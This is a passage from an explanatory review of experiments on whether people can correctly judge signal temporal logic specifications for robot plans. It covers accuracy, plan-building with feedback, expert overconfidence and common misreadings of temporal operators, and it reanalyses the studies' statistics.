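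One question stood out, with only 32% of answers correct. Its specification contained a "not", but other specifications with a "not" and similar or lower complexity had typical scores. Since 32% is below the 50% expected from guessing, many people may have misread the specification in the same way, although the lowest score in any set of questions is partly due to chance.

### What people built

Many participants could not reliably tell whether a single plan satisfied a specification, even when they had built the plan themselves. Without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the specification. Some missed a time limit by one step, others left out whole parts of the formula, and a few were too short to be meaningful. With feedback, the monitor rejected 108 of 506 plans, or 21%. The two percentages are not directly comparable because participants with feedback could use the monitor's hints and try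 again.

Hurley and colleagues expected people who built more plans that satisfied the specification to judge it more accurately. This was true when the specification was valid, but when it was invalid, wrong answers came with satisfying plans more often than right answers did.

This seems odd, but it mostly follows from the evidence each answer required.

| Specification | Participant's answer | Plans the participant had to build | Could these plans satisfy the specification? |
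|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | "Valid" (right) | Three that win | Yes |
| Valid | "Invalid" (wrong) | One that loses | No, because every satisfying plan wins |
| Permits a loss | "Valid" (wrong) | Three that win | Yes, if it allows enough winning plans |
| Permits a loss | "Invalid" (right) | One that loses | Yes, but it may be hard to find |

When a specification allowed losing plans, participants who wrongly approved it only had to build three winning plans, which they could do without any mistake. Those who correctly rejected it had to find a losing plan that met every condition. Participants who got no feedback could submit a losing plan that broke the specification and still get credit for answering "invalid". Some correct answers were therefore supported by faulty plans, and some wrong answers came from people who had understood each condition well enough to follow it.

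Hurley and colleagues suggest that building plans may focus people's attention on a small part of what the specification allows. A person who has just built three winning plans may feel they have tested the specification, even though they have not looked for a way to lose.

Building plans without feedback also seems to have been the most frustrating condition. Of the 14 participants whose comments expressed confusion or frustration, eight had built plans without feedback, five were in the control group and one had received feedback. They used words such as "overwhelming" and "mind boggling". Such reactions are a poor guide to whether an activity works. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, a study of university physics classes, students learned more from active teaching than from lectures but felt they had learned less.

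### Could the experiment have missed a benefit?

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) warns biologists not to treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, and recommends confidence intervals among other remedies. The same advice applies here. Participants with feedback scored 5 points higher than the control group. With 15 and 13 people left in these groups, and given the spread of scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +16 points. Combining the two building groups narrows the interval only a little, to about −5 to +14.

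The experiment is therefore compatible with a small loss of accuracy, no effect or a considerable improvement. Freeman and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.47 standard deviations, which would be about 7 points on this test. An experiment with groups this small would detect a benefit of that size only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would have required about 70 people in each group.

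Building plans may have helped less experienced people more than others. In the control group, participants with more experience in science and engineering tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.60, and this tendency looked weaker among those who built plans. But the correlation was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several groups, and the control group had too few inexperienced participants for a firm conclusion.

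Excluding people who gave up may have hidden some of the benefit of feedback. The researchers excluded four of the 17 control participants and three of the 18 who built plans without feedback, but only one of the 16 who built plans with feedback. They set the criteria after looking at how people had behaved. Control participants counted as giving up if they averaged less than one minute per question, while the limit for the other groups was two minutes. Participants who built plans could also be excluded for submitting nonsensical plans or giving up on several questions.

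If the excluded people were less motivated than the rest, removing them raised the control group's average the most. For example, if all eight had scored 50%, including them would lower the control group's accuracy to 59% and the feedback group's to 66%, increasing the difference between the groups from 5 points to 7.

The other decision was to mark an answer wrong if the participant guessed it after giving up. Five participants with feedback gave up on a total of eight questions out of 160. If half of their guesses were right, giving them credit would raise the group's average by less than three points. Control participants could also guess when they were stuck, but their correct guesses counted.

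With both adjustments, the difference could be as large as nine points, which might still be due to chance. The published difference of five points is therefore uncertain for reasons besides the small number of participants.

The statistical test that compares the three groups also contains an error. The published paper and the July 2024 preprint both give F(2, 42) = 0.0804 and p = 0.453. F compares the differences between groups with the differences within them, and p is the probability of an F at least this large if the condition has no effect. An F of 0.0804 would give p = 0.92. The authors may have misplaced the decimal point, since F = 0.804 gives p = 0.454. However, the averages and standard deviations in the paper suggest an F of about 0.4 and a p of about 0.66.

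The number 42 is also a problem because it implies that the test included 45 people. Only 43 remained after the exclusions, so the number should be 40. None of these corrections would make the result significant, but the errors leave some doubt about which participants the test included.

Even if building plans helps, it did not make people reliable reviewers in this experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the feedback group's accuracy is about 58% to 76%, so even at the upper end, roughly one judgement in four would be wrong.

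### Did people do better than in 2023?

An accuracy of 65% sounds much better than the 45% that Siu and colleagues found in 2023. But participants in 2023 chose among three answers, and those in 2024 chose between two, so guessing alone would raise the score from 33% to 50%. One can correct for this by asking how far people got from chance towards a perfect score:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

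A score of 0 means no better than random guessing, and 1 means every answer was right.

| Group | Accuracy | Chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, 2023 | 45% | 33% | 0.18 |
| All participants, 2024 | 65% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Control group, 2024 | 62% | 50% | 0.24 |

About half of the apparent improvement disappears in the fairer comparison, which includes only people who did not have to build plans. The remaining difference, 0.18 versus 0.24, is well within the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the control group alone runs from about 0.08 to 0.40.

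The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose every option equally often. This was probably not true in 2023, when participants tended to answer "valid". Someone who always answered "valid" would have had a corrected score of 0.25, higher than the actual average.

The tasks also differed in ways that no formula can correct for. In 2023 the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home, while in 2024 the robot only had to reach a goal. Participants in 2024 judged a third as many specifications, earned three times as much for each correct answer and did not have to recognise specifications that no plan could satisfy. The 2024 average also leaves out people who gave up. But the 2024 specifications were longer and more deeply nested. With so many changes, comparing the experiments can't show what made the task easier or harder.

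### The missing affirmation bias

The 2024 experiment did not reproduce the affirmation bias found in 2023, but its analysis included only about 430 judgements, compared with 1,860 in 2023. If about half of the specifications were valid, the 2024 analysis would probably have detected a difference in accuracy of 13 percentage points or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one. It should therefore have detected a bias as large as the one in 2023, unless much of the 2023 difference came from requiring participants to give the right reason for rejecting a specification.

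The building conditions may also have influenced which answer people chose. Without feedback, people had to build three plans to answer "valid" but only one to answer "invalid", and that one was allowed to break the specification, so anyone who wanted to finish quickly had a reason to answer "invalid". With feedback, people who answered "invalid" had to build a losing plan that the monitor accepted. No such plan exists for a valid specification, and finding one for an invalid specification was often difficult, so anyone who couldn't find one had a reason to answer "valid".

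If the software fully enforced these rules, participants with feedback could wrongly reject a valid specification only by giving up and guessing. Nearly all of their mistakes would then be approvals of invalid specifications, which allowed a loss. They got 33% of their answers wrong and gave up on about 5% at most, so more than a quarter of their answers would be mistaken approvals. If half of the specifications were invalid, these participants would have approved more than half of the invalid ones.

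The published analysis pools the three conditions and does not report each condition's accuracy on valid and invalid specifications separately. A tendency to approve in one condition could therefore have cancelled out a tendency to reject in another. Even without any bias, people who were 65% accurate on both kinds would have approved about one in three of the specifications that permit a loss.

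## Were experts more accurate, and did their confidence track accuracy?

In the 2023 experiment, people who knew formal methods judged specifications somewhat more accurately than people who did not. They were also very confident, whether they were right or wrong. MIT News reported this under the heading "Confidently wrong", but the finding comes from only 13 people.

### Who counted as an expert?

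In the 2023 experiment, the researchers used participants' self-ratings, with their own corrections, to decide who belonged in the familiar group. They did not test anyone's knowledge of formal methods. Hurley and colleagues used the same procedure in 2024, but only seven of their participants had a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and the average was 2.00.

The researchers only lowered self-ratings and never raised them, which probably kept most people with mistaken ideas about formal methods out of the familiar group. But anyone who knew the subject well and rated themselves modestly stayed in the other group, which would make the difference between familiar and unfamiliar participants look smaller than it was.

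Familiarity also differs from experience, since a rating of 4 or 5 could come from someone with one recent course or someone with 20 years of practice. Siu and colleagues describe 1990s experiments in which Rick Vinter and others tested computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. Years of experience with formal methods predicted correct interpretation better than type of training did, and short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

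Neither experiment tested robotics experts as a separate group. Hurley and colleagues did ask about experience in science and engineering, and they suggest that people who know the task domain would be more useful to study than formal methods experts.

### Expertise and accuracy

In 2023, more familiar participants tended to score higher. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.279, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the more familiar person always scored higher. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in participants' ranks (0.279² ≈ 0.078). Of two people with different familiarity ratings, the more familiar one would have the higher score roughly six times in ten.

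Siu and colleagues don't report the familiar group's average score. A correlation of this size would typically mean a gap of about ten percentage points, for example 53% for the familiar group and 43% for everyone else. On that estimate, the familiar group scored only slightly above the 50% they would have earned by approving everything. Scores also varied widely within the group, so formal training was a poor predictor of a particular person's score.

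The evidence for this modest relationship is weaker than it first looks. In the logistic regression, familiarity had a p-value below 0.001, but Siu and colleagues don't mention allowing for the fact that each participant gave 30 answers. A capable person would tend to get many of them right, so they shouldn't count as 30 independent pieces of evidence that familiarity helps. The rank correlation avoids this problem because it counts each person once. Its reported p-value is 0.019, although a correlation of 0.279 among 62 people would normally give about 0.028. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be negligible, fairly strong or somewhere in between.

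The results also showed no clear sign that training made people more suspicious. The familiar and unfamiliar groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose each of the three answers. The difference came closest to significance for "no plan can meet the specification" (p = 0.025), but Siu and colleagues had set a stricter threshold of 0.017 because they ran three tests.

In 2024, Hurley and colleagues detected no effect of familiarity on accuracy with either the original or the corrected ratings. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because an analysis of 43 people would detect a true correlation of 0.279 only about 44% of the time. The real chance was even lower, since scores on ten questions depend heavily on luck and few participants had high ratings.

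### Overestimation, calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be wrong in several ways, and a person can do well in one respect and badly in another.

Overestimation means believing one did better than one really did. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* gives the example of a student who thinks he got five of ten quiz questions right when he got three.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. In an example from *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a person who believes they matched 75% of faces and names correctly is calibrated if they did match 75%.

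*Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* computes discrimination as average confidence on correct answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. Someone who is 80% confident on average when right and 60% when wrong has a discrimination of 20 points.

The table shows three imaginary reviewers who each get six out of ten specifications right.

| Reviewer | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy | Discrimination |
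|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| B | 95% | 55% | 79% | +19 points | 40 points |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% | +30 points | 0 points |

Reviewer A's average confidence exactly matches A's accuracy, but it doesn't help identify the four wrong answers. Reviewer B is too confident overall, but a colleague could find B's mistakes by rechecking the answers B felt less sure about. Reviewer C is too confident and can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

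Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers often confuse a person's general level of confidence with their discrimination, which is how well their confidence distinguishes their correct judgments from their incorrect ones. The two need separate evidence, and the STL experiments provide much better evidence about discrimination than about general confidence.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

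Participants in the 2023 study rated their confidence in every answer on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Siu and colleagues compared each person's average rating for right answers with their average for wrong answers.

| Group | Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | p | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, 2023 | Slightly higher when right | 0.005 | 0.09 |
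| Unfamiliar group, 2023 | Slightly higher when right | 0.002 | 0.123 |
| Familiar group, 2023 | Not significant | Not stated | Not stated |
| Control group, 2024 | Not significant | Not stated | Not stated |
| Building without feedback, 2024 | Not significant after correction for three tests | 0.040 | Described as moderate |
| Building with feedback, 2024 | Not significant | Not stated | Not stated |

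The 2023 difference across all participants was real but tiny. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of people's average ratings can't be much more than 2, and it would be that large only if half the participants averaged 1 and the other half averaged 5. Even then, a d of 0.09 would be less than a fifth of a point. With a more realistic standard deviation of 1, it would be less than a tenth of a point.

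The small p-value means the difference was fairly consistent from person to person. Most people were probably a little more confident when they were right, but the difference was much too small for anyone to pick out the wrong answers from the ratings.

The 2024 results are harder to interpret because Hurley and colleagues used independent t-tests, which treat the ratings for right and wrong answers as though they came from different people. People vary greatly in their general confidence, and this can hide a small, consistent difference within each person. An independent test would have missed the 2023 difference too, since a d of 0.09 with 62 people would give a p-value of about 0.6.

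Participants in the STL experiments also gave few confidence ratings, either 30 or 10 each. A participant who judged ten specifications with 65% accuracy gave only three or four wrong answers, so one unusual rating could considerably change the average confidence on those answers. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested the effect of the number of judgements by making 2% of the ratings in large sets of confidence ratings less informative, lowering confidence on right answers and raising it on wrong ones. The average measure fell by about one standard deviation of its normal random variation with 400 judgements, but by only about a third of one with 50.

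Building plans did not detectably change people's average confidence. Hurley and colleagues think that building plans without feedback might help people match their confidence to their correctness, because that condition had the largest difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The result is worth following up, but it did not meet their threshold for significance.

People's confidence correlated positively with their scores in all three conditions, most strongly in the control group (0.55), but none of the correlations was significant after correction. Even a strong correlation would not have shown good discrimination, because confidence could identify the better reviewers even if each reviewer were equally sure of every answer.

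### More experience, more confidence

In the 2024 experiment, people with more experience in science and engineering tended to be more confident, both when they were right (correlation of 0.320) and when they were wrong (0.530).

If confidence rises faster with experience on wrong answers than on right ones, experienced people are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which would fit what Siu and colleagues saw in their familiar group. But Hurley and colleagues don't test whether the two correlations differ. With about 43 people, a difference this large could be due to chance, depending on how closely each person's confidence when right matched their confidence when wrong.

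Hurley and colleagues write that people with this experience performed better, which supports their extra confidence. The study's data only weakly support this claim, because they show no clear link between this experience and accuracy.

### What 13 people can show

In their results section, Siu and colleagues write only that the familiar group's data are "consistent with" equal confidence in right and wrong answers. They are right to be careful, because a difference could easily go undetected in such a small group.

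With only 13 people in the familiar group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. In the unfamiliar group, the p-value of 0.002 implies that the difference between each person's average confidence when right and when wrong had a mean of about 0.47 standard deviations. If the differences in the familiar group had the same mean and spread, a test on 13 people would have detected the effect only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five would have required about 38 people.

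The experiment could therefore easily have produced a significant difference among the 49 unfamiliar people but not among the 13 familiar ones, even if expertise had no effect on discrimination. Siu and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the two groups' differences, which they would need to show that experts were worse at recognising their own mistakes.

The rating scale may also have hidden some discrimination. An expert who feels 99% sure of right answers and 90% sure of wrong ones could rate both "very confident", and their discrimination would then appear to be zero. The familiar group's ratings were so high that they left little room for higher ratings on right answers. Rahnev found that a person's general level of confidence affected most measures of discrimination only weakly, but the problem gets worse when almost every rating is at the top of the scale.

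However, the data contain no evidence that the experts had good discrimination. A large difference, like reviewer B's in the table, would probably have been visible even with 13 people.

### Were the experts overconfident?

Siu and colleagues call their participants overconfident, particularly those familiar with formal methods. Researchers usually measure overconfidence by subtracting the share of correct answers from average confidence (Merkle, *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*). This works only if people state their confidence as a probability.

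Nobody can calculate the participants' calibration from the 2023 ratings, or say how much more overconfident the familiar group was than the rest, because the ratings are phrases such as "very confident" rather than probabilities. Someone who gets half of the answers right and rates every one "very confident" is overconfident by 20 points if they mean 70%, and by 45 points if they mean 95%. Two people could also use the same words for different probabilities.

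It is still reasonable to call the familiar group overconfident in the everyday sense. Hardly anyone would say "very confident" if they expected to be wrong about half the time, and the weak correlation between familiarity and score makes it unlikely that the group as a whole did much better than that. But this applies to the group's average, and some familiar participants had high scores that may have justified their confidence.

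Because participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, it is also unclear which kind of overconfidence they had. Moore and Healy distinguish overestimation of one's performance from overprecision, which means being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Being too sure of a single answer counts as both. Asking participants afterwards how many of the 30 specifications they thought they had judged correctly would have measured overestimation directly, without having to interpret verbal labels.

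### Could difficulty alone explain the pattern?

People often appear overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) write that on general knowledge questions with two possible answers, overconfidence typically turns into underconfidence when people get about 75% right. Participants in the 2023 experiment got 45% right, so one would expect them to look overconfident, although they chose from three answers rather than two.

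This need not involve any irrational bias. In Moore and Healy's model, people begin with an expectation of how well they will do, and then get an imperfect impression of how well they did. A sensible estimate combines the two:

estimated score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and should be higher when the impression is less reliable. Suppose a participant expects to get 20 of the 30 specifications right but gets 14, and their impression, though generally unreliable, is also 14. With w = 0.5, the best estimate is 17, which is three too high. If the test had been easy and the participant had got 26 right, with an impression of 26, the estimate would be 23, which is three too low.

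Part of the hard-easy effect is a statistical artifact. A person who has a 75% chance of getting each question right and always states 75% confidence could, by chance, score 80% on one test and look underconfident, then score 70% on another and look overconfident. Juslin and colleagues also point out that when people state confidence between 50% and 100%, anyone who scores below 50% must come out as overconfident. When they removed both distortions from published results, the hard-easy effect nearly disappeared.

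Merkle proves more generally that nearly everyone will show the effect on any realistic set of tests, including people with perfectly calibrated confidence and people whose ratings have nothing to do with the questions. The effect disappears only when people are almost certain of every answer. Appearing overconfident on a hard test is therefore poor evidence that someone judges their own knowledge badly.

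But difficulty can't explain why the familiar group was more confident than everyone else, because both groups judged specifications from the same pool. MIT News describes the experts as far more confident, although Siu and colleagues don't report a statistical test of the difference. Moore and Healy's model suggests one possible reason, which is that experts may have expected to do well because they usually do well with formulas. Suppose an expert expects 26 correct answers and gets 16, while a novice expects 15 and gets 13. If both have accurate impressions and w = 0.5, the expert's estimate is 21 and the novice's is 14. Both reason in the same way, but the expert overestimates by five and the novice by one.

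The experts may have been too confident on this task because they based their expectations on a different kind of work, where that confidence could have been appropriate. Siu and colleagues note that formal methods experts usually deal with specifications at a higher level, for example when building systems that learn them, and may have little practice validating them by hand.

Difficulty also affects discrimination. Fleming and Lau explain that the same person will seem better at recognising mistakes on an easy task than on a hard one. If a task is so hard that someone guesses every answer, they can't tell which answers are right, because they got those right only by chance.

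The 2023 participants were not far above chance, so some loss of discrimination was inevitable. A simple model, in which people either know an answer or pick one of the three at random, gives an idea of how much. Under this model, the average participant, who got 13.6 out of 30 right, would know 5.4 answers and guess the other 24.6, getting 8.2 of those right and 16.4 wrong.

If this person rated known answers 5 and guesses 2, their average confidence would be 3.2 on right answers and 2.0 on wrong ones. That difference of 1.2 points is more than six times the largest difference consistent with the 2023 results. People also partly know some answers, so the difference would be smaller even if their confidence matched their knowledge, but probably not as small as the one Siu and colleagues found. Low accuracy alone is therefore unlikely to explain why confidence differed so little between right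 and wrong answers.

A better explanation may be that people's mistakes did not feel like guesses to them. Someone who checked only the straight walk in the corridor example would approve both the faulty G[0,4] version and the valid G[0,5] version, for the same reason and with the same confidence. Training in formal methods could make such a person more confident, because they would know they had read the symbols correctly.

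Rahnev describes measures that divide a person's observed discrimination by the amount a standard statistical model predicts from their accuracy. These would more precisely separate the effects of difficulty from those of poor self-knowledge. They need questions with two possible answers, as in the 2024 experiment, but also far more than ten judgements per person.

### The strongest claim the data support

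The 62 participants in the 2023 study were, on average, almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. This is the best-supported finding about confidence, but it covers all participants, not only the experts. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods fit this pattern and gave very high confidence ratings, though familiarity was associated with only modestly better accuracy.

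The 2023 experiment does not show that people's confidence becomes less informative as they gain expertise, although Hurley and colleagues imply this when they write in their summary that expertise "decouples accuracy from confidence". Confidence was barely informative among the unfamiliar participants too, and the familiar group was too small to show that its confidence was any less informative. Nobody measured the same people before and after training.

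An experiment could answer the question by testing at least 40 people with several years of formal methods experience and a larger group without it. Participants would give the probability that each of their answers was correct and estimate their total score at the end. With both easy and hard specifications in the test, the researchers could also see whether the experts were less confident on the hard ones.

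## Why do people approve specifications that permit failure?

The data best support the explanation that many people look for a winning plan and stop when they find one. Ruling out every losing plan takes much more work than reading the formula, because people must combine the formula's time limits with the map and the robot's speed. Misreading operators causes further errors but can't explain most of the pattern. There is only weak evidence of a general tendency to answer "yes". Much of this is inferred from who got which answers wrong. The 2024 experiment recorded the plans that some participants had to build before answering, and four people thought aloud as they built theirs. But neither STL experiment recorded which plans people considered when they could answer without building any.

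### Do people misread the operators?

The best evidence on misreading comes from linear temporal logic (LTL), an older logic related to STL. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied misreadings of LTL with a survey in four rounds over two years. Before the survey, two of them had attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although the audience knew some LTL.

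| Round | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1, spring 2020 | 90 students on an applied logic course | Translate between LTL and English, and write questions for each other |
| 2, spring 2021 | 57 students on the same course | Answer 19 questions |
| 3, summer 2021 | 29 researchers with prior exposure to LTL | Answer 9 questions drawn at random from the Round 2 set |
| 4, spring 2022 | 11 students from the same course | Answer 19 questions while explaining their reasoning aloud |

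The first round was meant to find questions that exposed misunderstandings. In the later rounds, participants decided whether a single trace satisfied a formula, translated formulas into English, and wrote formulas for English sentences. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Of the 29 researchers, 22 worked at least partly in formal methods.

Greenman and colleagues count only four errors in what must have been 116 answers by the researchers about single traces. But the researchers got 15% of their translations from LTL to English wrong, and 28% of those from English to LTL. The difference could be chance, since there were only 87 and 58 answers respectively, but the students also had a higher error rate when translating from English to LTL.

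It appeared again in a later study by much the same group, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested people on LTL and on LTLf, a version for traces that end. One group of participants came from a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics for AI.

| Group | Wrong on single traces | Wrong from formula to English | Wrong from English to formula |
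|---|---|---|---|
| LTL survey, students, 2021 | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| LTL survey, researchers, 2021 | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| LTL survey, students, 2022 | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| Later study, symposium, 2023 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Later study, students after lectures, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Later study, students after lectures, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Later study, beginners before any lecture, 2022 | 27% | 48% | 66% |

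The single-trace figures for the LTL survey come from its counts of classified errors, so they may be slightly too low. The groups also answered different sets of questions, so it is risky to conclude that students fresh from a lecture did better than the symposium's specialists, who had 15 minutes during a conference. Within every group, however, judging one trace was the easiest task and writing a formula was the hardest.

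The most common mistake on single traces concerned "until". Take the formula "Red until Blue" and this trace:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5, repeated forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | on | on | on | on | on |
| Blue | off | off | off | off | off |

The formula requires Blue to come on in some state and Red to be on in every state before that. Blue never comes on, so the trace violates the formula. Many people said the trace satisfied it because Red stayed on throughout. They read "until" as in "closed until further notice", where the notice may never come. This misconception accounts for 29 of the 64 single-trace errors in the second round, nine of 14 in the fourth, and two of the researchers' four.

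Another misconception is that Red must go off when Blue comes on. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) trace it to the use of "until" in ordinary English, and give two sentences about robots as examples. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't require the robot to leave at once. The formal "until" allows Red either to go off or to stay on when Blue comes on.

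Such mistakes can lead to bad approvals when a reviewer reads a formula as stricter than it is, because the reviewer will overlook some of the plans it allows, and one of those may lose. A reviewer who reads it as looser still considers every plan it allows, plus some that it forbids. They may reject a valid specification, but the misreading gives them no reason to approve a faulty one. The survey's most common single-trace mistake, the "further notice" reading of "until", is a looser reading, so it would lead to wrongful rejections. It also can't have affected the 2024 STL experiment, which didn't use "until".

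Other misreadings are dangerous because they make a specification seem stricter than it is. One survey formula meant "if Red is on, it is on three states later". It had no "always" in front, so it applied only to the first state. Four of the researchers' 13 wrong translations were of this formula, mostly because they read it as a permanent rule. In the corridor example, someone making the equivalent mistake would read G[0,4](x ≥ −1) as a ban on cell −2 for the whole game and approve the faulty version.

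A mistake in writing formulas is even closer to the STL task. Participants had to express "the Red light is on in exactly one state". Several wrote a formula meaning "at some point Red is on, and from the next state onwards it is always off", which also allows the light to flash ten times before it stays off. Four answers from the researchers contained errors of this kind, and Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found 14 more people who made the mistake, some of them at the symposium. These people wrote a formula that fitted the trace they had in mind and didn't notice the others it allowed, as did whoever wrote the faulty corridor specification.

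It is hard to say whether this is a misreading. Greenman and colleagues think that people may want "eventually" to pick out the first time Red comes on, which would be a mistake about the operator. But someone who understands "eventually" perfectly could write the same formula if they checked it only against the obvious trace. The survey's authors say that another error, overlooking that a light might never come on at all, suggests "a kind of confirmation bias". They add that people might have avoided it if they had also had to give one trace that satisfied the formula and one that didn't.

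Misreading was common in the STL experiments, where a third of the plans that people built without feedback broke the specification. But participants who wrongly approved a specification had usually built plans that satisfied it, so they understood its conditions well enough to meet them. Putting the symbols into words didn't measurably help. Misreading therefore explains some of the errors, and perhaps many of the random ones, but not why people who understood a specification still wrongly approved it.

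### Do people stop after finding one winning plan?

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have been satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Here it would mean finding one winning plan that satisfies the specification and answering "valid".

Looking for a winning plan and generally preferring to answer "valid" would lead to different errors in the 2023 experiment, which had two kinds of invalid specification. Someone who looks for a winning plan will correctly reject a specification that no plan can satisfy, because they won't find one. Someone who simply prefers to answer "valid" will get both kinds wrong.

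| What the person does | Valid specification | No plan can satisfy it | Permits a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first winning plan | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Leans towards "valid" regardless | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reads the formula as too strict | Right, unless the misreading rules out every plan | Right | Often wrong |
| Reads the formula as too loose | Sometimes wrong | Often wrong | Right, if they search thoroughly |

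The results favour satisficing as the explanation. Siu and colleagues report a "particularly high error rate" only for specifications that permit a loss, and not for those that no plan could satisfy. However, this difference may arise because impossible demands are easier to spot, and the paper gives no percentages for the two kinds.

Satisficing can't fully explain the errors, though, because a competent satisficer would have scored higher than the participants did. Half of the specifications were valid, and a competent satisficer would get all of those right. They would also get every impossible specification right and so score above 50%, while participants averaged 45%. Many participants must also have misread conditions, failed to find a winning plan that existed, or guessed.

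The 2024 results further limit how much satisficing can explain. Every specification in that experiment had at least one plan that satisfied it. If each also allowed a win, a pure satisficer, who stops at the first winning plan, would have approved all ten and been right about only the valid ones. Hurley and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, even though people in the control group could stop whenever they liked, so at least some participants must have looked further.

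One possible reason is that the 2024 introduction showed participants, with pictures, the different ways the robot could lose. People in the building conditions also knew they would have to produce a losing plan if they answered "invalid". Both would draw attention to losing. But the two experiments differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

### Is there a general pull towards "yes"?

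Siu and colleagues also link the lean towards approval in their data to older findings in psychology. People take longer to process negative statements than positive ones, and tend to avoid the extra effort. They also tend to prefer leaving things as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. Siu and colleagues add that earlier work on the specification language Z found similar biases.

Status quo bias doesn't explain these approvals well, because the participants had never seen the robots before and rejecting a specification wouldn't have stopped anything already in operation. The pressure to keep a specification could be much stronger in a company that has already spent a year on it, but the experiment couldn't measure that.

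The other support comes from the reanalysis of the LTL survey by Siu and colleagues. Correct answers significantly outnumbered incorrect ones, except on traces that violated the formula (mismatches) in one round. In the second round, correct and incorrect answers also overlapped more on mismatches than on traces that satisfied the formula (matches). The authors see this as a parallel to their own result.

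The parallel is weaker than it looks, both for a statistical reason and because of how the questions were written. The exception seems to be the fourth round, which had only 11 students. A real difference can easily fail to reach significance in a group that small, and a significant result for matches but not for mismatches doesn't show that the two differ.

The questions were also designed to expose particular misconceptions, some of which produce a false "yes". The trace in which Blue never comes on is a mismatch, but anyone with the "further notice" reading will call it a match. Another example is the formula "Red" by itself, which concerns only the first state. The survey's slides, titled *Little Tricky Logic*, show that the typical mistake is to accept a trace because Red is on at some point. These two misconceptions account for 41 of the 64 single-trace errors in the second round and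 11 of the 14 in the fourth. They could therefore explain most of the trouble with mismatches, without any preference for saying "yes".

Even if the survey participants did have such a preference, it might not be what misled people in the STL experiment. Both tasks involve temporal operators and answers that are objectively right or wrong. But the survey participants all had training in LTL, saw no map, and judged one short trace they were given. They could reject a mismatch just by noticing what was wrong with it, whereas people in the STL experiment had to find a losing plan before they could reject a specification that permits a loss.

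### How much does the map add?

The search is far too large to carry out one plan at a time. Suppose the robot in the 2024 game can move in four directions or stay where it is. With five choices at each of 30 steps, the number of possible action sequences is

5³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10²⁰.

Checking every sequence at one per second would take about 30 trillion years. Most of these sequences break the specification or run into the edge of the map, but the rest are far too many to list. A person can only succeed by considering plans in groups.

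The valid corridor specification, the one with G[0,5], shows what that involves. A reviewer can sort all 59,049 sequences of moves by when they first enter cell −2: by step 5, at step 6 or later, or never. The first group breaks the "always" condition and the second misses the deadline, so only plans that never enter −2 can satisfy the formula, and every plan that satisfies it wins. The argument takes only a few lines, but the reviewer has to think of dividing the plans this way, and has to get the distance of five cells from the map and the speed of one cell per step from the rules. On a two-dimensional map with several opponents, there are more places to lose and more routes to each of them, so the right division is harder to find.

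This burden would explain why a specification's length and nesting, which are properties of the formula alone, had no detectable effect in either STL experiment. It would also explain why people with formal training did only slightly better, since they can know what G[0,5] means without knowing how far the robot can travel after step 5.

Specialists find it hard to compare a whole formula with what somebody intended, even when there is no map. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes software that turns sections of driving codes into LTLf formulas. The researchers first tried to check the formulas against the original texts, which averaged 273 words, but found this difficult and slow. They instead took single traces that violated a formula and checked whether each one also violated the text. The length of the texts was part of the problem, but the new method also required them to judge one trace at a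 time instead of all possible traces. The easiest part of the LTL survey differs from the STL task in the same way.

### Untrained people can read short temporal queries

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) found in *ASQ-IT* that people with no training can do very well with temporal logic, which suggests that reading it is not the main obstacle. ASQ-IT is a tool for exploring how an AI agent behaves, in this case one that drives a car on a simulated motorway. The user describes the kind of video clip they want, such as one in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The software translates the request into an LTLf formula and retrieves clips that satisfy it.

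The researchers recruited 40 members of the public online and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training, which included quizzes they had to pass, participants answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. They matched a clip to the query that could have produced it, a description to a query, or a query to a description. About 90% of participants were right on four of the questions, and on the other two they did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

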